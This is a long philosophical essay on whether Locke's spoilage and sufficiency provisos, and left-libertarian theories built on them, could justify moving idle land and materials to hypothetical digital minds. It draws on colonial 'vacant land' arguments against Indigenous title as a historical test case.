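# Locke's limits on property and the case for moving idle human resources to digital minds

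## The question and the ideas it needs

In 1689 the English philosopher John Locke argued that God gave the world to everyone in common, but that people can come to own parts of it through their labour. In his view, someone who fences and ploughs a field puts something of their own into it, which gives them a title that others must respect. Locke set two limits on such ownership. Under the spoilage proviso, people may own only as much as they can use before it spoils, and the excess belongs to others. Under the sufficiency proviso, whoever takes something from the common must leave "enough, and as good" for everyone else. Philosophers still disagree about how much these limits demand. Left-libertarianism is a modern family of views on which people fully own themselves, while natural resources belong to everyone in some equal way.

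The limits start to matter when a newcomer without a holding could use another person's property more intensively than its owner does. In recent years a few philosophers have considered an unusual newcomer, a computer-based mind that could multiply quickly and get far more out of an acre of land or a tonne of metal than a human owner does. If such minds came to exist, would Locke's limits, or the left-libertarian theories that build on them, justify giving these minds land and materials that their human owners barely use?

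### Digital minds, and what they could do with an acre

A digital mind, as the term is used here, is a computer-based mind that may have interests that matter morally for its own sake. Definitions vary. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, a survey of 67 experts, counted only computer systems capable of subjective experience. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, uses observable traits, such as goals that stay consistent over time, a stable personality and general intelligence. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* includes any system with enough evidence of moral status to make some consideration worthwhile, if only as a precaution, much as doctors should avoid hurting a coma patient who might still feel pain. The precautionary definition suits a discussion of property best, because governments may have to decide who can own what before anyone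 knows which machines feel anything.

Shiller acknowledges that such minds are still mostly hypothetical. The experts in the survey gave a median probability of 20% that someone will have created a digital mind by 2030, and 50% by 2050, though Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the sample probably over-represents people who take the idea seriously. Shiller thinks there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty range several orders of magnitude wide. This estimate, which looks much bolder than the survey's, is not directly comparable because it would include systems that behave like minds but experience nothing.

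A population of digital minds could grow about as quickly as someone can supply the hardware, because software can be copied exactly and cheaply. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, add that a digital mind may also cost much less to keep alive than a human. In their hypothetical, the energy that sustains one human for a month sustains ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life from the same energy.

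Sunlight gives a very rough estimate of how much computation an acre could support. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman starts from the fact that a human brain runs on about 20 watts. Roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. If people captured 5% or 10% of that, each person alive would have something like a million watts, enough to power computation equal to 50,000 brains. If the 5% figure is spread evenly over the Earth's surface, 100 acres gets about 8 megawatts, enough for some 400,000 brains' worth of computation. This assumes hardware as energy-efficient as a brain, which nobody has built. Nvidia's H100 chip, which Shulman treats as comparable to a brain in raw computation, draws up to 700 watts. At that rate, the same 100 acres supports about 11,000 brains' worth, which is still the population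 of a small town. These calculations don't settle whether any of that computation would amount to a mind with interests.

Shulman and Bostrom also introduced the term super-beneficiary, for a being that is "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". A town of 11,000 ordinary digital minds is a different case from one enormous mind that gains 11,000 times as much as a person would. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* conflates the two by listing fast reproduction among the ways to become a super-beneficiary. The objection seems right, and it matters for property. If a theory gives every person an equal share of the earth, a crowd of newcomers changes the shares, while a single super-beneficiary hardly does. If a theory sends resources wherever they do the most good, only the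 size of the gain matters. Most of the experts in Caviola and Saad's survey doubted that super-beneficiaries, defined there as minds with over a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare, would contribute much to total welfare within ten years, so on their forecast a crowd of ordinary digital minds is the nearer prospect.

### What an owner owns

The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone defined property as "sole and despotic dominion" over a thing, a phrase that Waldron and Penner (2026), in *Notes to Property and Ownership*, quote as a contrast to the modern view. On Blackstone's picture ownership is one solid right, and an owner either has it or lacks it. Most lawyers and many philosophers now prefer the picture that Tony Honoré, an Oxford legal scholar, worked out in a 1961 essay: ownership is a bundle of separate rights, and the contents vary from case to case. According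 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004), the ordinary title to a thing contains four of them:

- a liberty to use it;
- a right to exclusive possession, which puts everyone else under a duty to keep off;
- a power to let particular people in;
- a power to transfer the title to someone else.

Two more rights are important when the thing is unused. One is the liberty to destroy it, which is on Honoré's list. An owner can lack this liberty and still have the other rights. For example, the owner of a building in a historic district may live in it, rent it out or sell it, even though the city forbids her to knock it down.

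The other is the liberty to do nothing with the thing. American intellectual property law suggests that ownership need not include this liberty, though people tend to assume it does. *What's Wrong with Not Using Intellectual Property?* (Bone, 2018) explains that a patent owner can sue an infringer without ever having made or licensed the invention, and that an author keeps copyright in a manuscript she never publishes. A trademark owner, however, has to use the mark in trade, and patent owners once had to work their patents too. So legislators can include the liberty to do nothing in the bundle or leave it out. To say that an owner may leave a thing idle because it is her property therefore assumes what it should prove, and Bone's point applies to land as well.

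The bundle picture has critics, and their objections bear on whether a reformer can remove the right to leave land idle while keeping the owner's other rights intact. Some theorists regard the right to exclude as the core of ownership, so for them a rule that lets newcomers onto unused land takes away most of what the owner had. Others, including the legal scholar Larissa Katz, emphasize the owner's power to set the agenda for a thing. On that view, a stranger's use is a serious intrusion when it clashes with the owner's plan and a much lesser one when it fits.

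### Taking from nobody and taking over from somebody

People acquire property in two ways. Original appropriation makes someone the owner of a thing that no one owned before. Transfer moves a title from one owner to the next by sale, gift or bequest. Nearly everything people own today reached them by transfer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deep-sea fishing is probably the only large-scale original appropriation left. Once the first owners have their titles, transfers determine who owns what, and nobody is responsible for checking the overall distribution.

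On their face, Locke's provisos restrict original appropriation, the taking of things from the common. They may also restrict someone who buys the land centuries later. If each proviso is a test that applies only once, when the first taker appropriates the land, then digital minds arrive too late to object. But a proviso may instead work like a right of way, which binds every later owner, even one who paid in full and dealt honestly. In that case, a wave of newcomers could change what present owners may keep, although those owners have done nothing new. Locke's text does not explicitly settle which reading is right.

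Real titles are also messier than either version suggests, because many have force or fraud somewhere in their history. Robert Nozick, the American philosopher who revived Locke's theory in 1974, conceded that a state need not respect holdings that could have had a proper Lockean history but did not. This weakens some human owners' titles but does little to support digital minds' claims, because if somebody's great-grandfather stole a field, the heirs of whoever lost it have the best complaint.

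Digital minds might also acquire property by undisputed transfer. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, Assadi argues that AIs with desires that persist across contexts should be able to earn wages, make contracts and hold any kind of property a human can, including land. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar case for letting digital people hold property, and notes that by default they will have no legally protected rights. Under Assadi's proposal, a digital mind that wants a field could offer to buy it without appealing to a theory of waste. Locke's limits become relevant when the owner refuses the offer or the newcomer has nothing to offer.

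### Three holdings

Suppose that three owners each bought or inherited what they have, honestly, and that each has refused to sell to a newcomer.

A family owns a 100-acre meadow that they have never farmed and walk in on about ten days a year. This is an enjoyed holding, one the owner values and visits or preserves without producing anything from it. A newcomer who wants to use the land can object that the family doesn't visit it on the other 355 days. The family can reply that they enjoy having a meadow nobody has built on, and that it must stay that way all year for their visits to be worth anything. Stern (2024) gives this reply some theoretical support. Economists call a resource rivalrous when one person's use interferes with another's, and they usually have in mind two people who both want to do something with it. Stern argues that rivalry covers any clash between people's desires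 about what happens to a resource, including when one person wants to use land and another wants it left alone. On this view, the family and the newcomer are in real conflict even on days when the family is at home, though Stern's argument does not show who ought to win.

A trader owns a warehouse of refined copper that nobody has touched for thirty years. The copper is an idle holding, meaning that its owner puts it to no present use. Perhaps the trader is waiting for a better price, or has forgotten the copper is there. People have gone without whatever they might have wired with it in the meantime, but the metal is nearly as good as on the day it was stored. It also differs from the meadow in that miners and smelters put a lot of work into it, while the meadow is close to what nature provided.

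The third holding is an empty house with a failing roof. Its owner neither lives in it nor repairs it, so it decays every winter, leaving less for anyone to use, including the owner. The land under it does not decay. A theory that treats land differently from the things people make will have to apply to the house and the land separately, and may give a different answer for each.

### Four meanings of "reallocation"

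The claim that the newcomer should get the meadow, the copper or the house can mean at least four things, and an argument for one is often a poor argument for the others. For instance, showing that idle owners owe something to those without land supports a payment, but does not show that the owners have lost their titles.

The harshest meaning is that the title lapses when the owner stops using the thing, and a newcomer may take it and owes nothing. This is how a pure system of use rights would work. A right to a thing would last only while its holder was using it, the holder could not transfer the right, and other people could use the thing too so long as they did not interfere. Under such a system, the trader's right to the copper would have ended decades ago. The standard objection is that a passer-by cannot see what plan an owner has for a thing, and the family's meadow looks abandoned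 on 355 days of the year. "If it is not yours, keep off" is a much easier rule to follow, even though it also rules out plenty of harmless uses.

Alternatively, the owner could keep the title but lose the right to exclude others. Some countries have a "right to roam", which lets walkers cross private land. This works well where the uses are compatible, as when a stranger cuts through an orchard without damaging the trees. A cable buried under the meadow might be allowed on the same terms, but a hall full of servers would leave the family with the title to a meadow that no longer existed. Copper can't be shared this way, because once the newcomer has made it into wire, the trader has lost it.

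A proposal that seems gentler lets the owner keep the land and pay for holding it, usually through a yearly charge based on what the bare site would rent for. The family can then decide whether the meadow is worth the money. But the rent depends on what other people would bid, and if they could house 11,000 minds on the site, the charge might rise beyond anything a family could earn, forcing it to sell. So if the newcomers are rich enough, a charge can have much the same result as a lapse, except that the family gets the sale price, which the charge may have reduced to almost nothing.

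Finally, the state can take the property and compensate the owner, as governments do when they buy land for a railway. The state makes the decision, and the newcomer has no right to take the property itself. Compensation usually follows the market price, which leaves out any further value the walks had for the family. Compulsory purchase also doesn't depend on the claim that the owner wasted the property. A government could buy the meadow for digital minds while agreeing that the family had used it well, just as it can buy a thriving farm for a railway.

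## Locke's argument of 1689 and its two limits

The harshest of these four measures, ending an owner's title when the owner stops using the thing, has a basis in one sentence of Locke's about grass rotting in an enclosure. How much that sentence can support depends on the argument around it. In *Two Treatises of Government*, Locke was attacking Sir Robert Filmer, an English royalist who held that God had given the whole world to Adam as a private estate and that kings inherited Adam's authority. Locke drafted the book in the early 1680s, when its views could have got him hanged, and published it anonymously after the Revolution of 1688 had driven out James II. He argued that God had given the world to everybody in common. Filmer had already seen the difficulty with that view. If an apple belongs to everybody, it seems that nobody can eat it without everybody's permission.

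### From apples to fields

Locke's answer is in the fifth chapter of the second treatise, *Of Property*. He begins from two premises that he thinks agree (section 25). The first, which he draws from reason, is that people have a right to preserve themselves, and therefore to food and drink. The second, from the Bible, is that God gave the earth to "the children of men". He then sets out to explain how individuals could come to own parts of this common stock without an explicit agreement among the owners.

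Locke argues first that nobody can use a thing without owning it. Venison cannot feed a hunter until it belongs to him so completely that no one else has any right to it. Labour makes it his (27). Every man has "a property in his own person", so he also owns the labour of his body. When he picks an apple or kills a deer, he mixes that labour with something from the common, and other people can no longer take the thing without taking his labour too. Locke counts almost any effort as labour, including filling a pitcher at a fountain and chasing a hare. A servant's effort can also make something the master's property, since Locke lists "the turfs my servant has cut" among the things that become his.

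Locke argues that a gatherer needs nobody's consent. He asks whether a man's acorns became his when he digested them, ate them, boiled them, carried them home or picked them up, and answers that if picking them up did not make them his, nothing later could. If the man had needed the consent of all mankind, he would have starved despite the plenty around him. This is a good argument against requiring universal consent, but it proves less than Locke wants. Thomas Rutherforth, an English clergyman, objected in 1754 that the gatherer might simply be using the common store, as everyone has a right to do, without becoming its exclusive owner. People who eat from a shared store need others to leave the food on their plates alone, but they don't need a right to sell food, bequeath it or lock it away for thirty years. A defence of the trader's untouched copper requires those further rights, which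 the acorn argument doesn't establish.

Locke then considers the objection that, if gathering gives title, people may take as much as they like (31). He replies "Not so", because the law that gives property also limits it. Under this limit, the spoilage proviso, people may take only what they can use before it spoils, because God made nothing for people to spoil or destroy. Anything beyond that belongs to others. Someone who lets apples rot has therefore been holding other people's apples, which is a more serious charge than greed, and Locke adds that such a person is liable to punishment (37).

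People acquire land in the same way (32). A man owns as much as he "tills, plants, improves, cultivates, and can use the product of". He therefore has to work the land and use what grows there, and fencing it is not enough.

The sufficiency proviso first appears as a qualification to labour-mixing. Labour gives a title "at least where there is enough, and as good, left in common for others" (27). Locke compares the man who encloses a field to someone who takes a long drink from a river and leaves everybody else a whole river of the same water (33). The words "at least where" make labour enough when plenty remains, but leave open what happens when it does not. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron takes the phrase as a description of early abundance rather than a condition on owning anything. Chumbita (2019), in *Límites y licencias a la apropiación privada en el estado de naturaleza*, replies that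 Locke presents the measure as protecting neighbours' rights, so it must be a real restriction. Locke certainly believed that plenty had lasted. He thought the world would still have had enough land for twice its inhabitants if money had not led some people to hold more than they could use (36). The world's population has since doubled more than three times, though farmers also get far more from an acre.

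Locke next says that God gave the world "to the use of the industrious and rational", and that labour was to be their title to it (34). This is the sentence most useful to hard-working newcomers, including digital minds, which need not sleep. Locke limits it by adding that a man who has land as good left for him to improve should not "meddle with what was already improved by another's labour". The industrious may therefore claim wilderness, but a latecomer may not take his neighbour's farm if he has somewhere else to go. Locke doesn't say here what people may do if they arrive after every acre has an owner, as digital minds would.

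Locke says that underused land is not always open to people who would improve it (35). Even if an English common looks half empty, it is by law the joint property of a parish, and nobody may enclose part of it without the other commoners' consent. The land left after an enclosure would also be worse for them than the whole had been. Once a community has settled who may use a piece of land, an outsider does not gain a claim to it by planning to use it better.

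### Ten acres for a hundred

In *Of Property*, Locke supports enclosure by estimating that an acre of enclosed and cultivated land yields ten times as much for human life as an equally rich acre lying waste in common (37). A man who lives off ten enclosed acres therefore has what he would otherwise have needed a hundred wild acres to get, and he "may truly be said to give ninety acres to mankind". Locke then calls this estimate very low and puts the ratio nearer a hundred to one, which would raise the gift to 990 acres. He later gives the same two estimates as fractions, saying that labour accounts for nine tenths of the value of useful products, or more probably ninety-nine hundredths (40).

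The largest gap is in money (43). An English acre bears twenty bushels of wheat, worth £5 a year. An equally good acre in America might bring its Indian occupant a profit worth less than a penny, or at least "not one thousandth" as much. The fraction fits the prices, since £5 was 1,200 pence. But Locke has switched from comparing how well land feeds people to comparing what its goods would sell for in England, where the deer and fish that an American family ate had no buyer. He doesn't say that anyone measured these yields.

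Locke uses these figures to explain why one man's labour should "over-balance the community of land" (40), that is, defeat everyone's shared claim to it. On this account, a commoner who objects to a new fence has lost nothing, because the man who enclosed the land now leaves alone ninety acres that he would otherwise have had to forage over.

A newcomer might apply the same arithmetic to the family's 100-acre meadow. A hall of servers doing the work of thousands of brains would produce more than ten times as much as ten days of walks a year, on almost any measure of output. But if the newcomer takes the meadow, the family loses a hundred acres and is not left ninety elsewhere. Under Locke's test, owners may also keep land as long as they use its product before it spoils, even if someone else could use it better. If a higher yield gave title, a farmer who grew thirty bushels to the acre could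 evict a neighbour who grew twenty, and could then be evicted by anyone who grew forty.

A harder question is why a bigger harvest, if it is reason enough to override the claim of all mankind, is not also reason enough to override the claim of one owner. Locke's best reply is that the owner has put labour into the field, whereas the commoners put none into the wilderness. That protects the Devonshire farmer well, but it does much less for a family that has never worked its meadow and whose title rests on the law and on what it paid the previous owner.

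### Strangers on unused land

Locke applies the spoilage rule to land (38). If the grass inside a man's enclosure rots on the ground, or the fruit he planted perishes ungathered, that part of the earth, "notwithstanding his enclosure", counts as waste and "might be the possession of any other". The man's right to it lapses without payment, a court or a period of notice.

Read literally, Locke's rule counts against the family's claim to their meadow, however much they love it, because nobody mows or grazes it and its grass rots every autumn. Their best defence is that Locke allows people whatever they can use to "any advantage of life", and a walk through long grass may be such an advantage. He never considers this case. Most of his examples of use are practical, such as eating, feeding cattle, storing, bartering and giving away. But he also imagines a man who swaps nuts for a piece of metal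 because he likes its colour, and who keeps a diamond all his life (46). So pleasure in looking at a thing can be a good enough reason to have it, though this man keeps within the rule partly because diamonds don't rot.

Locke's spoilage limit applies more strongly to the empty house than to the meadow, because the house is decaying and nobody enjoys it. The limit doesn't rule out keeping the copper, which hardly decays.

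The lapse rule, though, applied before there were property laws. Locke states it in the past tense and illustrates it with Cain, who could take the ground he was able to till and still leave enough for Abel's sheep. In the same section he describes how growing families settled down, built cities, agreed on boundaries and fixed property among themselves by law.

Locke also gives an example from Spain, which had a king, a currency and landlords and so was closer to a modern country (36). He has heard that a man there may plough, sow and reap undisturbed on land to which he has no title except his use of it. The locals even feel indebted to him, because his work on "neglected, and consequently waste land" has produced corn they needed. This would be an excellent precedent for a newcomer if Locke's argument depended on it, but he reports it as hearsay and says he lays "no stress on" it. He also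 doesn't say whether the neglected land had an owner, and he mentions a right to the crop without saying that the farmer comes to own the land.

In section 45, Locke describes great tracts of land that still lie in common because their inhabitants have not joined the rest of mankind in using money and have more land than they can use. He had America in mind, and colonists used such reasoning against the people living there. The useful part for a newcomer today is his closing restriction that land can "scarce" lie waste in this way among people who have agreed to use money. All three of the holdings belong to people who have agreed to use it.

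The last passage comes from a chapter on conquest, where Locke argues that even a just victor may not take the losers' country (184). The victor may claim damages, but a war seldom destroys more than a year or two of harvests, and where all the land is owned, it is worth vastly more than that. Locke concedes that half a year's harvest is worth more than the land where there is more land than the inhabitants "possess and make use of", since there "any one has liberty to make use of the waste". This liberty is a step in an argument against dispossessing people, and it is a liberty only to use the land. It applies to the surplus beyond what the inhabitants both possess and use. On the most natural reading, that means land nobody has taken up, though the phrase could be stretched to cover land that people possess and neglect.

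### Money, large estates and the tax collector

Locke says an owner does wrong through "the perishing of any thing uselessly" in his possession, however large or small that possession is (46). His argument therefore doesn't support a newcomer who objects that an owner's holding is too big. Locke reaches this conclusion through a series of examples. A man who gathers more plums than he can eat before they rot may give some away, which counts as using them. He may swap the rest for nuts that keep a year, the nuts for metal, or his sheep for shells, and "heap up as much of these durable things as he pleased". He has wronged nobody, because nothing has rotted at any stage.

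In *Of Property*, Locke argues that money gives people a reason to want more land (47 to 49). He imagines an island with a hundred families, land enough for a hundred thousand times as many, and nothing that could serve as money. Nobody there would have reason to farm more than their household could eat or barter away. Likewise, a man with ten thousand excellent acres deep in America and no market within reach would let most of them return to the wild. Once there is a market, he can sell the surplus for gold and silver, which keep indefinitely. Locke says that by agreeing to value these metals, people have tacitly agreed to "a disproportionate and unequal possession of the earth", so a man may fairly own land that produces more than he can use (50).

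This argument protects a large estate whose owner sells the grain. It does not clearly protect land from which nobody takes anything, because the owner gets no gold for grass that rots where it stands. The copper also fits the argument less neatly than it first seemed. Locke says that people may hoard gold and silver "without injury to any one" because the metals don't decay, but he also remarks that they are of little use compared with food, clothing and transport. Copper doesn't decay either, so the trader passes Locke's test, but copper is useful, so hoarding it can deprive other people of something they need.

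The appeal to consent is weak, since most people have never had a real chance to refuse money. If it holds at all, it also holds for some digital minds. By Locke's reasoning, a mind that earned wages, as Guive Assadi proposes, would have accepted the unequal holdings that money makes possible, but a mind that had never used money would not have.

Once governments exist, Locke says, the supreme power cannot take from any man "any part of his property without ..." (138). A sergeant may order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon, but may not take a penny from him (139). Locke still allows taxes, because government costs money and everyone who enjoys its protection should pay a share. The consent they require is "the consent of the majority", given directly or through representatives (140). Reallocation through a yearly charge on land could therefore meet Locke's condition, and compulsory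 purchase by vote of parliament probably could too.

Locke's argument might even allow a law that ends an owner's title after long neglect, though he doesn't draw that conclusion. He forbids government to take the goods that are people's own "by the law of the community", but he lets legislators regulate property between one subject and another. If a standing law, published in advance, ended title after twenty years of neglect, an owner who lost land under it could hardly claim a legal right to keep it. But Locke clearly rules out a ruler taking a particular meadow from its owner and giving it to someone else because he thinks that person would use it better.

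### The claim of the needy

A newcomer in danger of perishing has a stronger argument than one who merely wants to build. In the first treatise Locke says that God has given the "needy brother" a right to "the surplusage of his goods" (42), meaning the goods of whoever has plenty. He is again answering Filmer, and argues that even if Adam had owned the whole world, he could not have made subjects of his descendants by threatening to starve them, because he would have had no right to withhold the food. Locke says justice gives people a title to what they honestly produce or inherit, and charity gives those with no other means to live a title to as much of another's plenty as will keep them from extreme want. He also puts need first in the chapter on conquest. If there is too little to cover both a just victor's losses and the upkeep of the loser's children, whoever has something to spare must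 give way to those who would otherwise perish (183).

Chumbita limits this right to the means of life in extreme need, and excludes land and other productive capital. He also rejects Waldron's view that neither the rich nor the government may resist when the poor take the surplus for themselves. Thomas Aquinas had allowed people in evident need to take what they needed, but Locke does not say this, and his own plan for reforming the poor law made people work for their relief and punished those who refused. Chumbita seems right about land, since the passage concerns relief. But the text is more open than he allows on whether the needy may take that relief themselves, since a title is of little use if its holder may never act on it.

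If a digital mind about to lose its power counted as one of Locke's needy, it would have a claim to electricity from somebody's surplus, but not to the meadow. The claim might be modest if, as Shulman and Bostrom suppose, such minds could live on far fewer resources than humans. Owners would not have to starve themselves to meet it, because Locke's duty to preserve others holds only when a person's own preservation "comes not in competition" (6). Locke has no rule for a world in which somebody can create a million needy claimants in an afternoon by copying one.

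### Macpherson against Tully

The main twentieth-century dispute about Locke's theory of property was over how much of it survives the arrival of money. In *Locke on Capitalist Appropriation*, C. B. Macpherson (1951), a political theorist at the University of Toronto, complained that scholars had hardly realized the theory's full importance. He developed his reading in *The Political Theory of Possessive Individualism*, published about a decade later. According to Isaac (1987), in *Was John Locke a Bourgeois Theorist?*, Macpherson finds three limits on ownership in Locke's early world and argues that money, and the wage labour that goes with it, overcome all three.

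The spoilage limit is the easiest to overcome, since gold doesn't spoil. For sufficiency, Macpherson relies on Locke's claim that enclosure increases the common stock. Once all the land has owners, people without any can still earn a living, and perhaps a better one, since Locke thinks an English day-labourer eats and dresses better than a king in America (41). The third limit is that people own only what they have worked on themselves. Locke removes it when he counts the turfs his servant cut as his own, because a master who buys labour owns what it produces. Macpherson concludes that Locke provides "a moral foundation for bourgeois appropriation".

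James Tully, in *A Discourse on Property* (1980), reads the same chapter as an argument for limits. He starts from the idea that a maker has rights over what he makes. God made people and the earth, so people hold the earth as users of God's property, for the purpose God set, which is to preserve everyone. On Tully's account, money corrupts this arrangement by leading people to want more than they need. Ince (2011), in *Enclosing in God's Name, Accumulating for Mankind*, reports Tully's political conclusion that the commonwealth must redistribute property to bring it back into line with God's command. Tully can point to a passage where Locke says that whoever joins a commonwealth also submits his possessions to the community.

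Neither reading has become the consensus. Karen Vaughn, in *John Locke's Theory of Property*, a survey of the literature, accepts most of Macpherson's account of how money works but rejects his claim that Locke thought labourers less rational than owners. Isaac finds Tully convincing about Locke's intentions, but thinks the theory still justifies important features of capitalism. Ince challenges Tully's side by asking why, if money is a mere convention that brings quarrels and corruption, people found governments to deal with the consequences instead of giving it up. He proposes that Locke's religion supports his approval of accumulation. On this account, God wants people to improve the earth, and money serves that purpose because few people will improve more of it than they need unless they can sell the surplus.

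On idle property, the two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. In a passage that Chumbita quotes, Macpherson grants that taking land whose produce will partly spoil is still against natural law. He says money makes it innocent to hold any amount of land and make it yield a surplus that the owner can turn into cash. So even Macpherson's Locke, who defends unlimited accumulation, has no particular defence for an unmown meadow. Tully's Locke offers little to a newcomer whose only argument is efficiency. If the commonwealth redistributes in order to preserve people, it should help those who lack the means to live, and a digital mind with a secure supply of electricity does not lack them, however productively it could use a hundred acres.

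Tully is right that the duty to preserve others continues after the invention of money, since Locke applies it to just conquerors in a world that already uses money. The text gives less support to Tully's claim that the commonwealth redistributes property. Locke never proposes dividing up estates, and he says explicitly that people found a way to possess land unequally and fairly.

### The spoilage rule without God

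The spoilage rule is puzzling. Suppose there are plums for everyone, and one man gathers a basketful and lets them rot. Nobody goes hungry, and any neighbour can pick as many as before. Yet in *Of Property* Locke says that such a man "robbed others" (46) and invaded his neighbour's share (37). It is hard to see whom he robbed, unless his right to take the plums came with conditions.

Locke argues that God gave the earth to people for their use, so anyone who takes something and wastes it goes beyond the terms of the gift, and the thing never stops belonging to everyone. People are themselves God's property, "made to last during his, not one another's pleasure" (6). Nobody may destroy himself, or even a creature that he owns, unless some nobler use requires it. Locke thinks little of wilderness for the same theological reasons. He holds that God commanded people to subdue the earth and cannot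 have meant it to stay "common and uncultivated" for ever (34). Scholars disagree about how far Locke's natural law depends on scripture rather than reason, but it is hard to explain why harmless waste is wrong without some divine purpose.

Without God, the wasted plums wrong somebody only if somebody else wanted them. The spoilage rule then no longer condemns waste amid plenty, which is merely foolish, but it extends to goods that don't decay. If others need copper and cannot get it, storing it in a warehouse for thirty years keeps it from them as surely as rot would have. Exchanging goods for money therefore no longer reliably avoids the limit, since the harm comes from shutting people out. A secular rule would restrict the trader more than Locke's did, and the family would have to show that its walks matter enough to weigh against what other people could do with the land. This makes the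 spoilage rule nearly the same as the sufficiency proviso.

The right to the means of survival depends less on religion. Locke based people's claim to food and drink on reason as well as the Bible, so someone who rejects the Bible can still accept the argument from reason. But that argument supports only what people need to live, and Locke also lets owners take what makes life comfortable. A secular follower who wants to justify owning these comforts needs a further argument.

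Digital minds fit badly into the theological version, since God gave the earth to the children of men, and Locke thinks the lower ranks of creatures exist for human use (6). His remarks on parents also bear on manufactured minds. Filmer's side claimed that fathers have absolute power over their children because they give them life, and in the first treatise Locke replies that fathers don't know how a child is put together (52 to 54). He allows that someone who could make a living creature, fit its parts to their uses and put a soul into it might have some claim to destroy his own work. But he challenges any man who thinks he has done this to list the parts of his child's body, explain what each is for, and mend it when it goes wrong. Engineers who train a large neural network would have trouble passing that test, because they don't place its parts one by one and often can't explain what a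 given part does. So Locke's argument may deny them ownership of the mind they have made, but it doesn't follow that the mind inherits a share of the earth.

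## The waste argument against Indigenous land, 1620s to 1992

English colonists in America had been reasoning in much the same way for sixty years when Locke wrote that a man who encloses ten acres gives ninety to mankind. Their dealings with the people already living there are the closest thing we have to a historical test of the newcomer's claim, because the colonists argued that they could lawfully take land from people who used it less productively.

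### Vacant soil

In 1629, a year before he led a fleet of Puritans to Massachusetts, John Winthrop wrote *Reasons to Be Considered, and Objections with Answers*. One of the objections was that other people had long possessed the land. Winthrop answered by distinguishing two rights to the earth. People had a natural right to it while they held it in common and sowed and grazed wherever they pleased. They gained a civil right to particular pieces by enclosing and working them. Winthrop wrote that the natives of New England enclosed no land, had no settled homes and kept no cattle, so they had only the natural right. He concluded that the English could take the rest of the land if they left the natives enough for their use.

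That condition is close to Locke's sufficiency proviso, and Winthrop also made a version of the ninety acres argument. He argued that the natives would learn from the English to get more out of part of the land than they had got from all of it, so the settlers would be giving them more than the land was worth. He called this a "valuable purchase", although nobody had agreed to sell. He added that God had sent a great plague, which left few inhabitants. Leavenworth (1999), in *The Best Title That Indians Can Claime*, writes that epidemics in 1616–20 and 1633–34 did kill as many as 90 to 95% of the people on the lower Merrimack River.

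Versions of the argument differ on how much land the English had to leave. In Winthrop and Higginson's *General Observations*, also from 1629, the natives keep "such places as they have manured [cultivated] for their corne", but the woods they hunted in no longer count as land they use. The phrase also weakens Winthrop's premise, since people with cornfields are improving land.

In his 1630 sermon *God's promise to his plantations*, the minister John Cotton listed three ways God makes room for a people. They may win a lawful war, the natives may sell or give them land, or they may find a place empty. Cotton thought it a principle of nature that vacant soil belongs to "he that taketh possession of it, and bestoweth culture and husbandry upon it". His example was Abraham, who claimed a well because he had dug it. Cotton also said that no nation may drive out another without a special commission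 from heaven, such as the Israelites had, unless the natives wrong the settlers and refuse to make amends. The settlers' claim therefore depended mostly on whether a place was vacant, and Cotton let them count a spot as vacant even if people lived elsewhere in the same country.

The General Court, the colony's legislature, wrote the argument into law. Nineteenth-century compilers dated its order to 1633, though the wording may come from the 1650s. The text in *Indian Land Cessions in the United States* gives the Indians a just right to whatever land they have "possessed and improved, by subduing the same". Under the rest of the order, printed in Thomas's *Massachusetts' Policy Toward the Indians*, all other land belonged to English people who held grants from the Court or would later receive them. Nobody could buy land from an Indian without the Court's licence, and a buyer who tried would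 forfeit the land. The Court therefore judged which land the Indians had improved, granted the rest to the English, and decided who could buy the land the Indians still held.

### Roger Williams and the king's deer

Roger Williams, a minister at Salem, denied that the land was vacant. He preached that the country belonged to the Indians, so the king had no right to grant it, and that the colonists ought to repent of their royal charter and send it back. His treatise on the subject has not survived, so the fullest account of his argument comes from an opponent, Cotton, who described the dispute in a 1647 reply to Williams.

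The colony's defenders told Williams that the English had either bought land with the natives' free consent or settled empty places. They cited the maxim *vacuum domicilium cedit occupanti*, roughly "an empty dwelling place goes to whoever occupies it". Williams answered that the Indians used the places the English called empty. They hunted over the whole country and burnt the undergrowth once or twice a year to make hunting easier. English noblemen kept great parks, and the king great forests, only for their game, and no one could lawfully invade them. Williams argued that if this land was property, the Indians' hunting grounds were too.

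Williams's argument doesn't depend on how much the land yields. He could concede that the woods would feed more people as cornfields, because the same was true of the king's forests. The family with the unfarmed meadow could make the same argument, which is the earliest defence in this dispute of land that people enjoy without cultivating it. But the Indians had a better claim than the family or the nobles, because they needed the venison.

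Cotton recorded several answers. One was that the king and nobles held larger territories because they did greater service to church and commonwealth. But a lord who did no service still kept his park, so his title can't have come from service. Cotton also said that English towns did not disturb the hunt, since the Indians caught deer in traps and not with hounds, and that the English paid when the Indians complained of being squeezed. If the towns did no harm, that would support a liberty to settle alongside the hunters, which is much less than a right to the land. The payments are hard to reconcile with the rest of his case, because settlers on vacant land would have had nobody to compensate.

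His claim that English parks were not only for hunting was better supported, since they also supplied timber, pasture for tame animals and homes for tenants. But the American woods also had several uses. Greer (2012), in *Commons and Enclosure in the Colonization of North America*, describes how the farming peoples of the northeast relied on the land beyond their fields for game, fish, fruit and other supplies, and treats the burning of underbrush as a way of managing the forest.

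Cotton's last answer was that he could not believe people had a just title to "so vast a Continent" if they did nothing with millions of acres except "burn it up for pastime". "Pastime" is an unfair word for how people got their food, but the worry about size is serious, and the comparison with parks doesn't remove it. If the king had kept half of England for deer while his subjects starved, his claim would have looked weak too. The objection supports a limit on how much land a people may keep for hunting when others have none. Applying that limit would require working out how much land the hunters needed, which Cotton did not attempt. The objection also doesn't make the hunting grounds unowned.

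Someone could also accept Williams's comparison and conclude that the nobles should lose their parks. In 1649 the Diggers, a group of poor English radicals who called the earth a common treasury, planted vegetables on common land in Surrey, and local landowners soon drove them off. The leaders of Massachusetts could hardly have argued that way, since their authority rested on a royal charter.

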